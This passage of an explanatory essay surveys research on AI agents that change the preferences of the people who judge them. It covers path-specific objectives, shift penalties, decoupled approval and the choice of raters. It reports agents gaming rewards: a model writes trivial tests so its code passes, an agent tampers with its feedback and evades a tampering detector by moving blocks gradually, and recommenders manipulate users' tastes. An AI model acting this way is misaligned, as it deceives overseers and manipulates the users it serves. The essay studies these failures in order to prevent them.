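| Conspiracy content, compared with inaction | −100 | 5 | 5 |
| On the list before the invitation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the list after the invitation? | No | Yes | Yes |

At the second check, everyone still on the list approves of the conspiracy content. If the designers had checked both stages together, natural Bob would have vetoed the plan.

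ParetoUD alone gives the agent no reason to seek this outcome, though the agent could reach it by accident when several policies pass. Developers create an incentive if they break ties between passing policies with a long-term reward, such as approval. The agent then gains by choosing early steps that nobody objects to but that remove people who would object later.

The agent could have a similar effect in two other ways. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers could study many different people to learn which selves a person could become. If the agent has already made its users more alike, the missing types of people won't appear in the data and will have no veto. The agent could also make inaction worse. Once people depend on a system, every version of them may prefer almost anything it does to having it suddenly stop responding.

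Designers could block all three routes by keeping the original list and baseline forever. But then a person's first self could permanently rule out changes that every later self would welcome, which is a form of lock-in.

### Weighing one self against another

If no single self should decide and unanimity is too strict, the selves could share the decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should choose when the choice may change what they value. One of his characters, Aneri, can join the police or work in conservation. Conservation suits her present values. Police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

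Another character, Cheragh, is in a similar situation to Derek. Writing her great novel would raise her literary standards so that the book fell short of them. She'll regret her choice whether or not she writes it, so predicting how she will feel afterwards can't settle what she should do.

Pettigrew's answer is that he should treat himself as a collective of different selves. The collective chooses by a weighted average of what its members value. Applied to Bob, with weight w on his natural self and 1 − w on the conspiracy theorist, one step of each action is worth

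doing nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w)

showing conspiracy content: −100w + 100(1 − w)

Doing nothing is better if w, the weight on natural Bob's preferences, is above about 0.65. If the conspiracy theorist's scores were twice as large, the threshold would be 0.78. A weighted average therefore depends on measuring both sets of preferences on a common scale, which unanimity does not require.

Carroll and colleagues call the framework a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. If people reassess the weights at each decision, they may make plans they later abandon. It is also unclear how to separate weights from values, because natural Bob's −100 may already express how little he wants a future conspiracy theorist to count. Pettigrew's problem also differs from the agent's because Aneri is choosing her own future, while the agent is shaping someone else's. If the agent gives weight to every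 self it could create, it has a reason to create the ones that are easiest to please.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) considers the case where someone else influences a person's choices and preferences. Supporters of "nudges", such as listing healthy food first on a menu, say that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given full information and time to reflect. In Pettigrew's example, the government nudges someone who prefers to remain child-free into adopting. They bond with the child and are sincerely glad afterwards. The nudge passes the test even though it seems plainly illegitimate, so the test has the same weakness as final reward.

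An obvious repair is to require the person's approval both before and after their preferences change. Pettigrew thinks this simple test still fails. According to Carroll and colleagues, his final version requires approval at both times by the person's "global" values, which give some weight to what the person values at other times. They describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test.

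Pettigrew also gives a case in which being glad of a choice later is a bad guide to making it, even though nobody has steered the person's preferences. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there will be no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that child and won't wish she had waited, but this is a poor reason not to wait.

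### Judging the way people change

It may be better to ask whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate than to choose which version of the person to serve. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. An AI system should avoid causing illegitimate changes and avoid preventing legitimate ones. An agent that locks in people's current values fails the second requirement even if it never manipulates anyone.

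For Ammann, the legitimacy of a preference change depends on how it happens. One person suspects that jazz has something to offer, goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. Another ends up with the same love of jazz after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Ammann tentatively suggests that the difference lies in how far people direct the process and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. A recommender that feeds someone jazz videos until they are obsessed falls somewhere in between.

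This approach distinguishes the accurate flood map from the forged one without requiring a judgment about how much the town should spend. It also explains why many people would treat Bob and Diana differently although their numbers are identical. But Deborah's case shows that a legitimate process can still lead to a bad choice, and some changes that people reasonably want, such as becoming a parent, are hard to reverse.

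Self-direction is also hard to assess when an agent controls the options. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about adaptive preferences, which adjust to what seems possible without the person intending it. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. The kitchen robot produces such a preference when it blocks the plates until its partner learns to like carrying onions. It tells no lies, and the partner picks up every onion freely. Not every adaptation is bad, since someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming. The robot's case is suspicious because the robot created the obstacle and benefits from the adjustment.

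### Permitting influence within limits

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will shape what people want and tries to say how much, and in what ways. Its agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over time, but only with policies that respect certain meta-preferences about how the person may change. The paper proposes five:

- **Inner coherence:** the agent must not create too much conflict between a person's passing wants, goals, commitments and values.
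- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person must not regret the course of events by more than a set amount.
- **Bounded influence:** the agent may move the person's preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the agent is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

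These limits would allow the accurate flood map and rule out the forged one. They could also let Diana's trainer nudge her, within reason. Reflective endorsement would be dangerous as the only test, because Bob, the conspiracy theorist, endorses his own conversion. The limit on influence is meant to stop the agent from manufacturing that endorsement.

The paper makes bounded influence precise by comparing the agent's policy π with a baseline policy π_0. The gap at time t is

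Δ(t) = d(average θ_t under π, average θ_t under π_0)

where d is some measure of distance. The gap must never exceed δ_max, and the sum of the gaps over all steps must not exceed a budget B.

Suppose a resident would have stayed at a share of 0.5 over ten meetings, δ_max is 0.1, and B is 0.5. The agent may hold her 0.1 away from 0.5 for five meetings, or 0.05 away for all ten. A small lasting change can therefore use as much of the budget as a larger temporary one, even if the lasting change comes from her learning something useful.

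The formula has two weaknesses. First, δ_max caps the distance from the baseline, so the agent may use the whole allowance in a single step, even though the paper describes δ_max as a limit on the speed of change. Second, the formula compares averages, so an agent that moves the resident to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability has a measured gap of zero. The same kind of averaging let Armstrong's chess agent swap its goals undetected. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the probabilities of whole sequences of preferences, so it would detect this kind of change.

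Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework on a working system. The paper deliberately leaves open the distance measure, the baseline and every tolerance. The choice of baseline alone can decide a case. For a tutoring system, the paper suggests comparing the pupil with one taught by a human tutor. A baseline of no intervention would be harmful for someone with an addiction, because it would protect the preferences that are harming them.

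### Who sets the limits?

In the model, the tolerances are fixed numbers that the agent can't change. In practice, somebody has to set them. If developers ask the residents how much persuasion they would accept, the answers depend on the residents' cognitive states. An agent could use its first small allowance to convince people that they should be more open to persuasion, and so gain a larger allowance at the next review.

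The economist David George considered a version of this regress in 2001, when he based people's welfare on their second-order preferences, meaning their preferences about what to want. According to Carroll and colleagues, he argued that first-order preferences are the ones that usually change, and that we can still judge welfare as long as the two kinds don't change together. That assumption is reasonable for someone who takes up smoking and wishes they hadn't, but it is much less safe when an agent benefits from changing both together.

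Some researchers would not leave the limits to the individual. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two others, argues that preferences don't adequately represent human values. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. Similarly, a doctor doesn't need to work out a patient's deepest preferences to know that forging a test result is wrong.

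Public standards are harder for an agent to shift than one resident's mood, particularly if people set them before the agent arrives. But standards that nobody can revise would lock in one generation's view of which changes in people are acceptable. If the town council can revise them, the agent no longer gains by persuading a resident to accept more influence, but it may gain by persuading the council.

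## Can an agent be trained to leave preferences alone?

The rules considered so far all require someone to decide which preferences to serve or which changes to permit. Some researchers have tried to avoid that decision by training the agent so that it gains nothing from changing people's preferences. In the flood example, such an agent would need to know the residents' ideal shares to make a good proposal, but it would have no reason to change them.

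### Tracing the paths to the reward

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent can affect and what affects its reward. It has nodes for the agent's decision, its reward, and each other relevant feature of the situation. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness affects attendance too, so the lecturer would benefit from healthier students, but the decision has no effect on illness. The lecturer may therefore have a reason to use the decision to control attendance, but not to control illness.

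Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a general version of this test for a single decision. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a feature X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through X to its reward. To define the incentive itself, they imagine that X responds as if the agent had taken some other action d, while everything else responds to the action it actually took. If U is the agent's total reward and U_X(d) is its reward in the imagined case, there is an incentive over X when, for every optimal policy, some d gives

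E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U]

If no path runs through X, the two sides are always equal, because either the decision doesn't affect X or X doesn't affect the reward. This rules the incentive out. If there is a path, the two sides differ for at least some choice of numbers, which shows only that the incentive is possible. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and the test's reliability depends on how well the designers know which arrows exist.

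An agent rewarded for agreement fails the test, because its messages affect what residents want and what they want affects the reward. Designers could remove the first effect only by stopping the agent from telling people anything that might change their minds. Everitt and colleagues remove the second. Their redesigned recommender system uses a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, often called a frozen preference model. This model predicts which posts the user would click on, and the predicted clicks replace real clicks as the reward. The user's opinions may still change, but the reward no longer depends on the change.

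A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example of how this helps. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 50% and on a panda post with probability 40%. But anyone who clicks on one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. The expected number of clicks works out as follows:

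| Posts | Expected clicks if opinions change | Expected clicks by original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises real clicks creates panda enthusiasts. With the frozen model, it shows cats.

The model has to predict what the original user would have clicked on, but ordinary click records already include the effects of earlier posts. Developers could get cleaner data by showing each user only one post, but the same commenter points out that they would then have very little data and probably much worse recommendations.

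### When short-sighted training reveals the incentive

Designers can also shorten the agent's horizon to a single step, so that it can't gain by changing people's preferences now to earn more reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how reliable this is. They call an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would raise the agent's score, but the agent would never learn to do so more often than by chance, even with unlimited training. They found that seemingly harmless changes to the training method can lead the agent to learn to act on a hidden incentive.

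One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next reward by 1. Cooperating stands for giving up some reward now to get more later, for example by making users easier to please. An agent that maximises only its current reward should defect every time, which is what the designers want in this test.

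Agents trained in the ordinary short-sighted way almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their learning settings. With this addition, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still optimising only its current reward, but those that had cooperated earlier were earning more when they were compared, so selection favoured them.

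Selection isn't the only cause. Q-learning with a one-step horizon and no population also failed in three of five runs, where the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This learner usually repeats its last action, so in most of its experience cooperation earns 0 and defection earns −0.5. It can then attribute the benefit of its earlier cooperation to cooperating now.

This matters for AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine. Developers who keep whichever version makes groups converge most are doing a slow form of population-based training. Each version could pass the path test by itself, even though choosing between versions this way rewards influence over people's preferences.

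Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if one learner made its environment more favourable, another would benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. Swapping also worked in a test where a program could make later numbers easier to predict by making a bad prediction now.

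One attempt to train an agent to leave preferences alone failed in a simulated news recommender. Users belong to several types, and the system tries to predict which topic each user will click on. Showing a topic to a type of user always increases that type's interest in it, and types that like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive to change users' interests. The simulation's rules guarantee that interests will drift, so it can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change people. The results do show that a different training method can increase the drift even when the measure of success stays the same.

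### Rewarding only the effects that bypass preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. They start from the idea of delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are an example. Designers can't easily list which beliefs an agent should promote, and it might be wrong of them to try. With a path-specific objective, they don't have to. The method has four steps:

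1. Designers name the delicate state, Z. In the flood example, Z would be the residents' ideal shares.
2. They choose a default action, ā, such as reading out a neutral summary, and estimate Z(ā), the way the delicate state would have developed if the agent had taken it.
3. For each action a that the agent might take, they calculate the reward as if everything else had responded to a but the delicate state had responded to ā.
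4. They train the agent to maximise this calculated reward.

Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)), where U is the reward, a is the agent's action, and Z(a) is people's preferences given that action. The action therefore affects the reward partly through preferences. The path-specific objective, U(a, Z(ā)), instead uses the preferences people would have under a fixed baseline action ā. Since Z(ā) doesn't depend on a, the agent's action can't affect the reward through preferences.

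Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short way.

A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, and calculates rewards as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. It therefore values the short way at 0 even after a push, and goes the long way for a reward of 1. Designers could also stop the standard agent by deducting 11 for a push, which would bring its total to −1. That works when there is one obvious wrong to penalise, but nobody can set the right penalty for every possible change in someone's political beliefs.

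The agent still responds to changes in the delicate state. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it updates its calculation and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so occasionally pushed the person by accident. After those accidents it also took the short way, and its average reward was 1.43. They think designers would often want this behavior. It is more worrying when the delicate state is someone's opinion. An agent that accidentally talked a resident into a higher share last week may take the new share as given this week and base its proposal on it.

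### Choosing the default

The default can be any action or policy, but some choices make more sense than others. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed:

| Default | What designers assume | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Preferences develop as they would under some trusted policy | What residents would want after hearing from a neutral clerk |
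| State baseline | Preferences follow a known natural trend | Today's shares, plus the usual rise after a wet winter |
| Fixed state | Preferences stay as they are | Today's shares |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of people. The fixed state is the easiest to use, but it makes sense only if preferences would have changed little anyway. With any baseline, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the path reappears.

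Several older proposals are versions of this method. A frozen preference model uses a fixed state. Counterfactual reward learning, in which the agent pursues the goal people would have given it under a default policy, uses a policy baseline. So does decoupled approval, in which the judgement is on a different action from the one the agent took. Context swapping is a rougher version. It moves each learner to users whom other learners have influenced, which is a little like meeting users who developed under a default policy. But each learner returns to the same users after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies of the environment also become less alike over time, and Farquhar and colleagues think this is why swapping failed in the news recommender.

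Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical question. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender can become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's interests. A mediator could similarly benefit if the two residents who want shares of 0.1 and 0.2 left in frustration. The remaining residents want 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so a proposal of 0.8 would score 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the best proposal to the full group. Nobody's preferences would have changed. Designers would therefore have to treat attendance as delicate too, because a path-specific objective that protects only preferences wouldn't remove the incentive to make those two leave.

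### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in the same simulated news recommender, with users' interests as the delicate state. They kept population-based training but scored each recommender by how well it would have done if users' interests had followed the default. All three defaults slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty, meaning how often each type of user came back, still changed as much as it had without the method. The researchers intended this because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty with good service.

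Context swapping looked better at first, but only because it slowed learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end it had caused more drift than doing nothing.

However, users' interests drifted even when a random recommender chose the articles, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows them the same topics, so it changes their interests more than a random one does, even when a path-specific objective has removed its incentive to do so.

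For this reason, the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that side effects are unlikely to do much harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while many others try to influence them. A single example can prove that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. The evidence on chatbots isn't very reassuring, because models still shifted people's views on policy after Hewitt and colleagues had told them not to persuade anyone.

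Some side effects are also systematic. Suppose the content that most interests someone, given their present views, also radicalises them. A recommender scored by their original preferences will still show it to them, because their original self would have clicked on it. The forum commenter explained Russell's worry about extreme content in a similar way. If that explanation is right, removing the incentive to change people would leave much of the problem in place.

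### Penalising the change itself

An alternative is to predict how a system will change people and train it to avoid changes that look suspicious. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose doing this before a recommender reaches any users. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under a new recommender.

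One approach is to pick some preference changes to trust and flag any that depart far from them, without defining what makes a change bad. One reference point is the preferences people started with. Another is their "natural" preferences, ideally defined as what people would come to want if they could see and consider all the available content. Since nobody can do that, the approach uses the preferences people would develop with a recommender that chooses at random.

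To score a recommender, they take the items that users chose and calculate how much those items would have appealed to the same users with their initial preferences, and with their natural ones. Training with the penalty adds both scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight:

current engagement + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. All the users started close together. The researchers made people's choices more predictable in some regions of the circle, so that a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there. The users also adapted their tastes to what they expected to see, rather like the fox with the sour grapes. The average scores were:

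| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender with a long horizon shifted users' tastes into one small region. Users were highly engaged once their tastes had changed, but with their natural tastes they would have disliked what they were consuming. The recommender with a one-step horizon did this to a lesser degree, although it was not rewarded for planning ahead.

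The penalty greatly improved both of the other scores, which is unsurprising because the penalised recommenders trained on them. The drop in current engagement is more informative. Under the long-horizon recommender, it fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement would probably disagree.

The penalised recommender also fails the path test. Part of its reward is still current engagement, so it can still gain by changing people. If a change added 10 points to current engagement and took 4 points off each of the other two scores, the recommender would gain 2 points overall and make the change. The added terms score the items that users actually chose, so the recommender can also raise its reward by keeping people's tastes close to what they were, which risks lock-in. A path-specific agent gains nothing by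 changing people's preferences or by keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues think such indifference is often preferable, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

However, the penalty acts on side effects, which a path-specific objective ignores. The choice between them depends partly on whether it is worse for a system to change people without any incentive to do so or to discourage them from changing. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach is conservative and will penalise some harmless policies. For example, a recommender could lose reward for introducing someone to a hobby they came to love, if random recommendations would never have led them to it.

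### Estimating what would have happened

Both methods depend on knowing how people would have developed without the agent's influence. Researchers can look this up in a simulation, but they have to estimate it in the real world. Carroll and colleagues tested how much having to estimate it matters by hiding the simulated users' true preferences from their model.

A recommender trained with penalties from the model did almost as well as one with access to the true preferences. The model also correctly rated both of the penalised long-horizon recommenders above both of the unpenalised ones. But it overestimated the score, by natural preferences, of the recommender that herded users, giving 2.05 when the true score was −1.09. A developer relying on that estimate would have concluded that the natural versions of these users would be fairly content. The researchers also had to assume that they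 knew how preferences turn into choices, though moderate errors in this assumption did little harm.

Real people are probably harder to predict. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured how far people's beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models, some of which had hidden incentives to manipulate them. When other language models tried to predict the size of each shift, their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Looking for manipulative tactics is no substitute for predicting the shift, because their presence didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

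These results are also a reason for caution about simulations in which language models play the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a fixed profile, based on a real person's history, and a second profile that changes with what the recommender shows them. This is richer than a rule that people always grow fonder of what they see, but the changes in taste are still a language model's prediction of how a person would change.

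Path-specific objectives have a deeper problem than prediction error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify the quantity their agent is supposed to maximise, except for effects that take only one step. Suppose the mediator holds a public meeting about flood barriers. The meeting produces better cost estimates, which improve the final plan, but it also changes what residents want. The path-specific objective should count the first effect and exclude the second. It therefore needs the reward that would result from combining the plan made with the meeting and the preferences residents would have had without it. Designers can't observe this reward, because they can't both hold the meeting and cancel it in the same town. They can calculate it in a simulation, or in reality if they make further assumptions that no experiment can check.

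Armstrong and Gorman show how an agent can go wrong in filling this gap. Their example comes from a patented technique for selling items in mobile games. The system matches a new player against a stronger opponent who is using an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon must be the reason, and buys one. Designers could remove the incentive to mislead players by having the system predict purchases from the player's original opinion of the weapons.

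This works if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that is no better than a cheap one. Players learn the same things about sword fighting whichever sword the opponent uses, so only their opinion of the weapons differs. But if the expensive weapon is a mace, players who face it learn how to use one as well as coming to overrate maces. The system now has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but still rated them as before. Its data probably include no such player, and they fit both the theory that opinions drive purchases and the theory that knowledge does. If the system adopts the second theory, replacing the player's opinion with the original one doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps promoting the mace.

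A few unusual players might learn about maces without changing their opinion of them, such as an artist who buys the mace because it looks good. But the system would then base its treatment of everyone on those few players.

The same thing could happen in the flood example. If residents who learn how flood barriers work nearly always want more of them, the agent can't separate the knowledge from the preference in its data. An agent that treats only the preference as delicate may keep changing it by changing what residents know. In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who designed the original recommender agreed that an agent can influence something without having an incentive to control it. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

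Designers could also treat knowledge as delicate. One commenter considered this option and noted that the agent can achieve less with each feature designers treat this way. For example, a mediator that gets no credit for anything residents learn has little reason to inform them.

### Tests on language models

Language models have made it possible to try some of these ideas outside simple simulations. *MONA* applies the path test to agents that take several steps. At each step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control everything that affects its later rewards. A MONA agent earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the current action, so it has an incentive to control only those two things and the current state.

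In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests and then for passing them, so the tests it wrote affected how its code was judged. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Its code passed them easily but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but much better on the good ones, although both methods used the same rewards for each step.

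This is encouraging evidence that removing a path can change what a language model learns. But the standard was a set of tests rather than a person's preferences, and the task had only two steps. The researchers also had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at the task for training to make much difference. The method doesn't prevent sycophancy within a single reply. And if a developer trained many such agents and kept those with the highest total reward, that selection could bring back the longer-term incentive.

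*Resist and Update* (2026) addresses sycophancy within a single reply. It aims to make a model's answers respond to evidence but not to who is asking or how insistently. The method runs the model twice, once on the user's real message and once on a version without the pressure. In the pressured run, it then shifts the part of the model's internal activity that governs what it reports towards its value in the neutral run. According to the paper, this made models resist pressure while still updating on evidence, which neither steering the model's activity as a whole nor training on its outputs achieved.

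This helps the model keep its answers when a user pushes back, whereas a path-specific objective is meant to stop the model from changing the user's preferences. The two are related, because a chatbot that doesn't give in to a resident's mistaken belief about flooding won't reinforce it. But a chatbot could resist her pressure and still talk her into a higher share.

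## Who should judge the agent, and when, so that it gains nothing by persuading them?

Path-specific objectives and shift penalties change what the agent earns reward for. Designers could instead keep approval as the reward but collect it from people the agent can't influence, or before it has a chance to influence anyone. In the flood example, they might ask residents who have never spoken to the agent, or ask everyone before it says anything.

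### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose decoupled approval, in which people rate one action while the agent takes another. Each step of training works like this:

1. In situation s, the agent draws two actions, a and k, independently from its current policy.
2. It takes action a, which may affect how people give ratings.
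3. People rate k, as something the agent could have done in situation s.
4. Training uses the rating to make k more or less likely.

Suppose people's honest approval of k is h(s, k), and taking a leads to a new situation s′ in which every rating rises by c(s′). The policy's settings then change by

α × (h(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s)

where α is the learning rate and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. The distortion c(s′) depends on a, but the agent drew k separately, so on average the distortion contributes E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 and can't all rise together. The expected update is therefore the same as with honest ratings.

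Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. A neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval instead of people, and it didn't penalise tampering.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
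| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it couldn't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agent began to maximise approval of each action instead of a long-run total. After that, it tampered only when it came across a block on its way to the apples. A chatbot can influence someone in every message, so a short horizon would probably help less there. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

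The proof assumes that a distortion raises every rating equally, whichever action people are rating. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of those same actions in particular. Persuasion often works this way. Suppose the agent in the flood example can give residents a neutral summary or a stirring speech for high spending, and currently does each half the time. With invented numbers, the average ratings might be:

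| | Neutral summary | Stirring speech |
|---|---|---|
| Honest approval | 6 | 4 |
| Residents rate what the agent just did, and the speech adds 5 to any rating | 6 | 9 |
| Decoupled, and the speech adds 5 to any rating | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Decoupled, and the speech adds 5 only to ratings of the speech | 6 | 6.5 |

If the speech only puts everyone in a good mood, decoupling restores the honest gap of 2 points. If the speech makes residents keener on such speeches, training can still favour it. Decoupled training makes the speech more common if the agent starts out giving it more than 40% of the time, and rarer if it starts below that. This fits a suggestion by Uesato and colleagues, which they haven't proved, that the guarantee might survive if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. But if the speech converts residents permanently, they will rate it at 9 whatever the agent does afterwards,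 and starting from a low rate no longer helps.

Decoupling has another gap when the actions are messages, because people have to read a message to rate it, and reading it may persuade them. Decoupling prevents the message the agent sends from inflating the rating of a different message, but the message under review can still inflate its own rating. Raters must also judge the consequences of actions that nobody took, which is harder than judging what happened.

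### Choosing judges the agent can't reach

Designers could also change who gives the verdict or when they give it. The four options below are proposals, and the case for and against each rests on reasoning, not on trials of agents trained this way. All four let the agent score higher by making a better proposal, as the designers intend. They differ in how far they block the other three routes to agreement:

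| Source of the verdict | Changing what people report | Changing what they believe | Changing what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never met the agent | Blocked | Blocked, even if the new belief is true | Blocked |
| Preferences recorded beforehand | Blocked | Blocked, even if the new belief is true | Blocked for that session only |
| Ratings after a delay | Mostly blocked | Blocked if the belief fades or people find out it was false | Blocked if the change fades |
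| Agreement beyond that of groups without the agent | Open | Open | Open |

A panel of residents who have never met the agent gives the strongest protection. If the panel has the same spread of views that the five residents had originally, the agent does best to propose the plain compromise, because moving the five to 0.9 no longer raises its score. But if panel members read the agent's case for its proposal, the agent can persuade them instead. If they see only the proposed share, they might reject a good plan because they haven't seen the flood map that justifies it. Designers could have someone else brief the panel, as organisers of deliberative polls do, but the quality of the verdict would then depend on whoever wrote the briefing. Unexposed people also become hard to find once many residents use the same agent or talk to neighbours who do.

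A related design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, which Uesato and colleagues cite, goes further by never training a question-answering system on an answer that its human supervisor has seen. The system therefore can't gain anything by persuading a reader, but developers need another way to score the answers nobody reads.

Recording preferences beforehand needs no extra people, and the Habermas Machine already works roughly like this when it picks a statement to suit opinions that members have written down. But the agent can still gain by persuading people if the group meets again and the designers take a fresh record first. Suppose the agent proposes 0.5 at the first meeting and scores 0.72 on the recorded preferences. During the discussion, it talks the residents at 0.1 and 0.2 into wanting 0.5, so the same proposal scores 0.86 on the fresh record at the second meeting. An agent that maximises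 its total over both meetings gets 1.58 by persuading them and 1.44 by leaving them alone. Designers could keep using the first record, but this would hold the agent to views that residents may have outgrown or made up on the spot when first asked. The agent must also have no part in taking the record, since the wording of a question can change the answer.

Waiting before asking for a rating removes the reward for influence that wears off. If the change in the two residents' views faded as much as AI persuasion did in the experiments with elite debaters, the proposal of 0.5 would score 0.74 at a late rating instead of 0.86. A delay also gives people time to discover lies, such as a false claim that a booking succeeded. However, it still rewards influence that lasts. A method that moved the two residents only half as far, but whose effect never wore off, would score 0.79, so an agent that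 learns from late ratings has a reason to look for more durable persuasion. The agent can also renew its influence if it stays in contact with people while the designers wait. And people get used to what a town builds, so a late rating partly measures how well they have adapted.

Rewarding the agent only for agreement beyond what comparison groups reach without it doesn't change its incentives. The agent can't affect the comparison groups' level of agreement, so subtracting it doesn't change which action earns the most reward. If the comparison groups reach 0.72, the fair compromise earns nothing and moving everyone to 0.9 earns 0.28.

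Such groups are more useful for auditing a finished system. Random assignment would show how far the agent moves opinions, including side effects that its reward never encouraged. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could use tampering detectors to decide whether to release an agent. Using the detectors in training is riskier because the agent may learn to evade them. Like the comparison with deliberative polls, such an audit measures how far opinions move but not how the agent moved them.

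### Can voters control an agent that shapes their views?

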